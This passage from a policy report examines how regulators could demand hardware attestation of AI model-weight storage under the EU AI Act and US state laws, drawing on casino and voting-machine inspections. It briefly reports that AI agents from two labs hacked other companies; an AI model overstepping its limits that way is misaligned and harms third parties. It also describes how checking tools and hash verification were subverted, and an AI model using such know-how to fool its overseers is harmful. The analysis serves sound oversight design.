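A developer without attestation could truthfully answer a request for information by saying it has none. The Commission probably cannot use such a request to make the developer install it. To do that, the Commission would have to use its separate power to order measures, and show that the developer's security was inadequate without attestation.

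The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). A similar dispute could arise over the theft of a model before its release.

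### How an EU evaluation could include attestation

If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation doesn't mention attestation or confidential computing, but the Commission may request access to source code, to the infrastructure that hosts the model and to anything the provider's employees can reach, which is broad enough to include attestation evidence.

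An evaluation of the storage system described earlier, with 12 storage servers and one key service, could work like this:

1. The Commission's decision lists the evidence it wants, the conditions and the deadline.
2. The Commission appoints an independent laboratory as its expert.
3. The laboratory sends nonces at times that the developer cannot predict.
4. Its staff check the quotes and logs on the developer's premises, so that the detailed records stay there.
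5. They run negative tests on a copy of a server.
6. The laboratory sends the Commission its findings and a hash of the evidence.

The regulation also permits access to the weights. Evaluating weight security rarely requires them, and another copy would give thieves another target. Since access must be appropriate to the objectives, a developer would have a good argument against such a request.

The Commission may have difficulty finding an expert, because the firms most useful for the work, those with experience of such systems, are also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. Trail of Bits has audited Meta's confidential VMs, and Irregular has designed such a system with Anthropic. The Commission has to consider any contracts that the expert has had with the developer, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts do not automatically exclude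 a firm, but the Commission would have to explain its choice.

Another provision lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access to the model, so that the developer cannot watch the evaluation. But if the key service stops logging, nobody can later tell whether a key released during that time went to the Commission or to a thief. The key service could instead record only a time and a case number for each release, while the laboratory keeps the details.

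The regulation also allows for information in real time or near real time, and the Commission decides how the developer sends it and for how long. The Commission could therefore require a daily verification result throughout an evaluation. This provision is the clearest legal basis in the EU rules for repeated attestation, although a permanent feed after the evaluation would be harder to justify.

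### Two kinds of signature

Documents submitted to the Commission need a qualified electronic signature. A person makes this signature with a certificate from a supervised provider, and it has the same legal effect in the EU as a handwritten one. A TPM's signature does not qualify, so a developer would put the quotes in a file and have an authorised person sign it. The two signatures would identify the chip and a person who can answer for the submission.

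If the Commission cannot verify the signature on a document, and the sender does not correct the problem when given the chance, the Commission treats the document as not received. It is unclear whether this rule applies to a broken TPM signature inside a properly signed file. The Commission could avoid the question by specifying in its request that a TPM quote without a valid certificate chain counts as missing.

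A court can doubt an attestation even if its signature is valid. Courts in the EU cannot reject a document merely because it is electronic, but they decide what it proves. US federal courts can admit a computer-generated record if a qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results, and state courts have their own rules. In both the EU and the US, the developer's opponent could call an expert to explain attacks such as TEE.fail, so a regulator should keep the chip list, firmware rules and inspection records that support each result.

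### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law does not require attestation or any other particular technology.

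Attestation could still become enforceable through the framework. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that only attested machines can receive its decryption keys. If 40 unattested machines receive them, the developer has violated its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits false statements about compliance with the framework. A developer that promises only "industry-standard protection" takes much less risk, so the law may encourage vague descriptions.

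| Law or bill | What it provides | How attestation could enter |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework, with penalties for breaking it | The developer includes it in the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours | The framework, or evidence about an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | The auditor asks for it |
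| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private organisations, approved by the state, that certify developers | The organisation makes it a condition |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | A state register of AI auditors | Indirectly, through the auditors' conduct |

In the US, attestation probably fits most naturally into an independent audit. An auditor could run the verifier, choose the dates of the checks and compare the results with interviews and inspections. But if the audit's scope is limited to confirming that the developer followed its published framework, and the framework does not mention attestation, the auditor may have no reason to ask for it.

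SB 813 and AB 1405 address the risk that a developer may choose a friendly verifier. A state could withdraw approval from a careless organisation or remove an auditor from the register. Registration alone would not show that an auditor can interpret a TPM log, so the state would also have to test the auditor's skills.

### False, failed and missing reports

None of these laws sets a frequency for attestation, so the regulator or auditor would have to choose one. The answer depends on the power it uses:

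| Power | Who could run the verifier | How often | False report | Missing report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request | The developer's verifier | Once, by the deadline | Possible fine for incorrect or misleading information | Possible fine for an incomplete answer |
| EU evaluation | The Commission or its expert | At unannounced times during the evaluation | Probably a failure to give proper access | Possible fine for refusing access |
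| Independent audit | The auditor | At each audit, or between audits by agreement | Loss of a favourable opinion, and possibly fraud | A gap that the auditor should disclose |
| Published framework in California | The developer | As often as the framework promises | Possible penalty for a false statement | Possible penalty if the framework promised the report |

EU fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. That maximum should deter lying more than a $1 million penalty would, though the fine for one misleading answer might be far lower.

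The Commission has five years after a deception to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect or misleading information. If a developer submitted forged reports in March 2027 and an employee disclosed this in 2029, the Commission could still act. The regulator should therefore keep the evidence, reference values and status lists for ten years.

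A failed check does not necessarily mean that the developer's report was false, because a routine update can cause a mismatch on a healthy server. A regulator could give the developer 24 hours to explain an unknown measurement and treat it as a security incident if no explanation arrived. An unexplained mismatch would justify an investigation, but it would not prove that the developer had broken the law.

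Developers also need a reason to report failures themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points to aviation, where incident reporting is separate from liability and an independent body investigates. A regulator could likewise promise not to penalise developers for failed checks they disclose within a day, while keeping the right to punish forged evidence or ignored flaws.

### How casino regulators check machines

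Casino regulators have long faced a similar problem. A slot machine may run an approved program today and a dishonest one tomorrow, and customers cannot see the difference. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer submits the program, and the regulator's laboratory or a private one examines it.
2. The regulator approves that version, and the laboratory records its hash.
3. Inspectors visit the casino, read the program from the machine and compare its hash with the approved one.
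4. They seal the part of the machine that holds the program.

Older machines kept the program on a chip that an inspector could remove and put into a reader. Newer ones can send a hash through a port. Some protocols let the inspector supply a random starting value for the hash, which, like a nonce, prevents the machine from returning an answer it prepared earlier.

A rigged machine could still keep a clean copy of the approved program and calculate the hash from that copy. GLI-11, a widely used standard from the private test laboratory Gaming Laboratories International, therefore requires a check that does not depend on the machine's software. A TPM only partly meets this requirement, because it relies on the server's software for its measurements.

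In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris defeated Nevada's checks on slot machines while working for the state's regulator, the Gaming Control Board. He was a programmer whose job was to find weaknesses in gaming machines. He altered the board's checking equipment so that inspectors who used it planted his code in slot machines. The machines then paid out when an accomplice inserted coins in a particular sequence.

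The inspections did not uncover the scheme. Investigators caught Harris in 1995, after an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City and his behaviour made the casino suspicious. Harris had predicted the winning numbers from his knowledge of the game's program. He received a seven-year prison sentence and served about two years.

The inspectors were honest and followed the procedure, but they had no independent way to check their tool. A regulator's attestation laboratory would have the same weakness if one employee could change the verifier and its list of accepted hashes.

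### How election officials check voting systems

In the US, the federal Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems, and many states add their own tests. An accredited laboratory examines the source code and compiles it under controlled conditions to produce a "trusted build". Officials record the build's hashes and can later compare them with hashes of the files on a county's machines. This closes part of the gap between source code and binary that makes attestation of a developer's private software difficult.

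In 2020, Texas state examiners found faults in the hash check written by ES&S, the largest American voting-machine company. The script could report a match without making a valid comparison, and ES&S staff often ran it for the counties.

This meant that some of the passing results were worthless as evidence, though it did not show that anyone had altered the machines. WhatsApp's Private Processing had a related fault, in which the main service started even after a check had failed.

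An AI storage server would be harder to supervise than either kind of machine:

| | Slot machine | Voting system | AI developer's storage server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the software | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The developer, using many outside components |
| Who examines it beforehand | The regulator or a laboratory | An accredited laboratory | An auditor, if the developer hires one |
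| Who supplies the reference hashes | The regulator or laboratory | The laboratory and officials | Normally the developer |
| How often the software changes | Rarely | Rarely | Perhaps every week |

The last row limits how closely a regulator could copy these procedures. Certifying a voting system can take months, and election officials have sometimes kept outdated software because an update needed new approval. For a server that holds model weights, delaying an update could be more dangerous than installing it. The regulator could examine the loader and the key service in advance and let the developer approve routine updates to other components, subject to later review.

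### Who should control the checking tool

The Harris and ES&S cases call for different safeguards. An independent tool would have helped the Texas counties. It would not have stopped Harris, because his employer was already independent of the casinos, and Nevada needed protection against its own staff.

A regulator's laboratory could start by testing the verifier with bad evidence. Before each round of checks, it would submit one quote with an altered hash, one with an old nonce and one without its list of reference values. The verifier should reject all three. The third test checks for the kind of fault the Texas examiners found and takes only minutes.

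To guard against a corrupt employee, the laboratory could require approval from two teams, as recommended for WhatsApp, before anyone changes its verifier or reference values. A second laboratory that rechecks a sample should build its own verifier. The tool should only be able to read evidence, not change the server. Under these rules, someone like Harris would need an accomplice in the other team and would still risk being caught by the second laboratory.

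Chip makers' verification services also leave the vendor in control of the tool that checks the evidence. A regulator could use NVIDIA's service for routine checks and repeat a sample of them with its own verifier. This would catch faults in the service but not false reference values, because the regulator would still need NVIDIA to supply those values and the certificates.

### Two ratings of technical readiness

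Two 2026 studies by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rate 20 ways of governing AI on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers the hardware used for AI, and *Beyond Training* covers the use of trained models.

| | Hardware study, April | Inference study, September |
|---|---|---|
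| What the TEE would attest | What a developer computed, such as a training run or a safety test | Which model produced an answer |
| Readiness | Requires research and development | Near-term, roughly two to three years |
| Value for a domestic regulator | Strong fit | Supporting role |
| Value in an international agreement | Applicable with caveats | One of five central tools |
| Value under industry self-regulation | Strong fit | Blocked, because no independent body verifies the evidence |

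The hardware study rates remote attestation as near-term on commercial TEEs, but as needing research if it must withstand attacks by a state with physical access to the chips. It lists physical inspection as currently deployable.

Neither study rates how well attestation works as evidence of weight security. Providing such evidence is in some ways easier, since developers can already buy the components for attested key release. The lower rating for hardware rests partly on the claim that confidential GPUs cannot yet work together. The GPUs in an eight-GPU Blackwell server now can, although the largest training runs need thousands of GPUs across many servers.

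The September study rates 20 mechanisms against developers, operators, users and people who modify a model, each at three levels of resources. It rates none of them adequate against a state-level operator, and TEE attestation is one of only three with even partial value. Ansari reasons that such an operator could compromise the attestation infrastructure, which is consistent with the published attacks.

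A regulator can use the two studies as an inventory but should not treat their scores as measurements. Some ratings are hard to explain. The September study rates TEE attestation as adequate against an operator with medium resources but not against one with few. The April study says that the tools best suited to domestic regulation, including TEE attestation, are deployable or near-term, but its own table puts TEE attestation in the research category. One person assigned the ratings in both studies. For the April study, another rater checked the readiness ratings of seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but nobody rechecked the ratings by opponent or by type of regulation.

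The September study also argues that a single domestic regulator has little use for evidence that it must verify alone, whereas several countries could share a verification authority. The casino example suggests that such evidence can be useful to a single regulator, since Nevada checked hashes for its own purposes without a treaty. Its main difficulty was securing its own tools.

Ansari rightly advises governments not to pass laws that assume immature technology already works, because nobody could enforce them. For weight storage, a regulator could ask for attestation where suitable hardware exists and accept inspections and isolated networks elsewhere. A deadline for every accelerator to attest would be premature while several major chips have no trusted execution environment of their own.

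### The skills and standards that agencies need

An agency can start asking questions without a large laboratory, but someone on its staff must be able to judge the answers. At a minimum, that person should know how to replay an event log, follow a certificate chain and recognise a policy that exempts too much. The agency also needs someone to track firmware flaws and update the minimum versions.

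Examining the software behind the hashes takes far more work. The two outside reviews of WhatsApp's service together took about 175 working days. If ten developers each needed a similar amount of review every year, the work would take about 1,750 days, or about eight full-time specialists working 220 days each. These specialists would also need to understand AI accelerators and accept a public salary, so an agency would probably have to hire outside laboratories for much of the work.

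The Commission is preparing secure environments where it can test advanced models itself instead of relying only on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Staff who run these environments could learn much of what attestation requires, though testing a model's behaviour is different from examining a key service.

Existing standards cover parts of the problem. The IETF's architecture defines the terms, and the European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a security specification for AI computing platforms. The specification includes secure boot, decryption tied to particular hardware, confidential computing and tamper-resistant logs, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a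 developer complies with the Act.

A standard for regulatory use would have to be more specific. It should state which files and settings the measurement must include, how soon an approval expires, which results the verifier reports, how long everyone keeps the evidence, and which bad inputs every verifier must reject. Laboratories could then seek accreditation to run these tests, as voting-system laboratories already do for theirs.

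Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose that the information used in an automated compliance check should be comprehensive, current and attestable. They describe remote attestation as an open problem, but they mean verifying facts about a whole AI system, including its training data. A regulator can already get current and attestable information about a storage server. A comprehensive record is harder to get because of the gaps in coverage described earlier.

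The Commission could run a three-month pilot to test how much of this works in practice. One willing developer would attest its key service every day, with an independent laboratory as the verifier. The laboratory would secretly introduce a few harmless faults and record how many the checks caught, how many false alarms occurred and how much staff time each alarm took. The Commission could then use those figures to set deadlines and decide how often to require new evidence.
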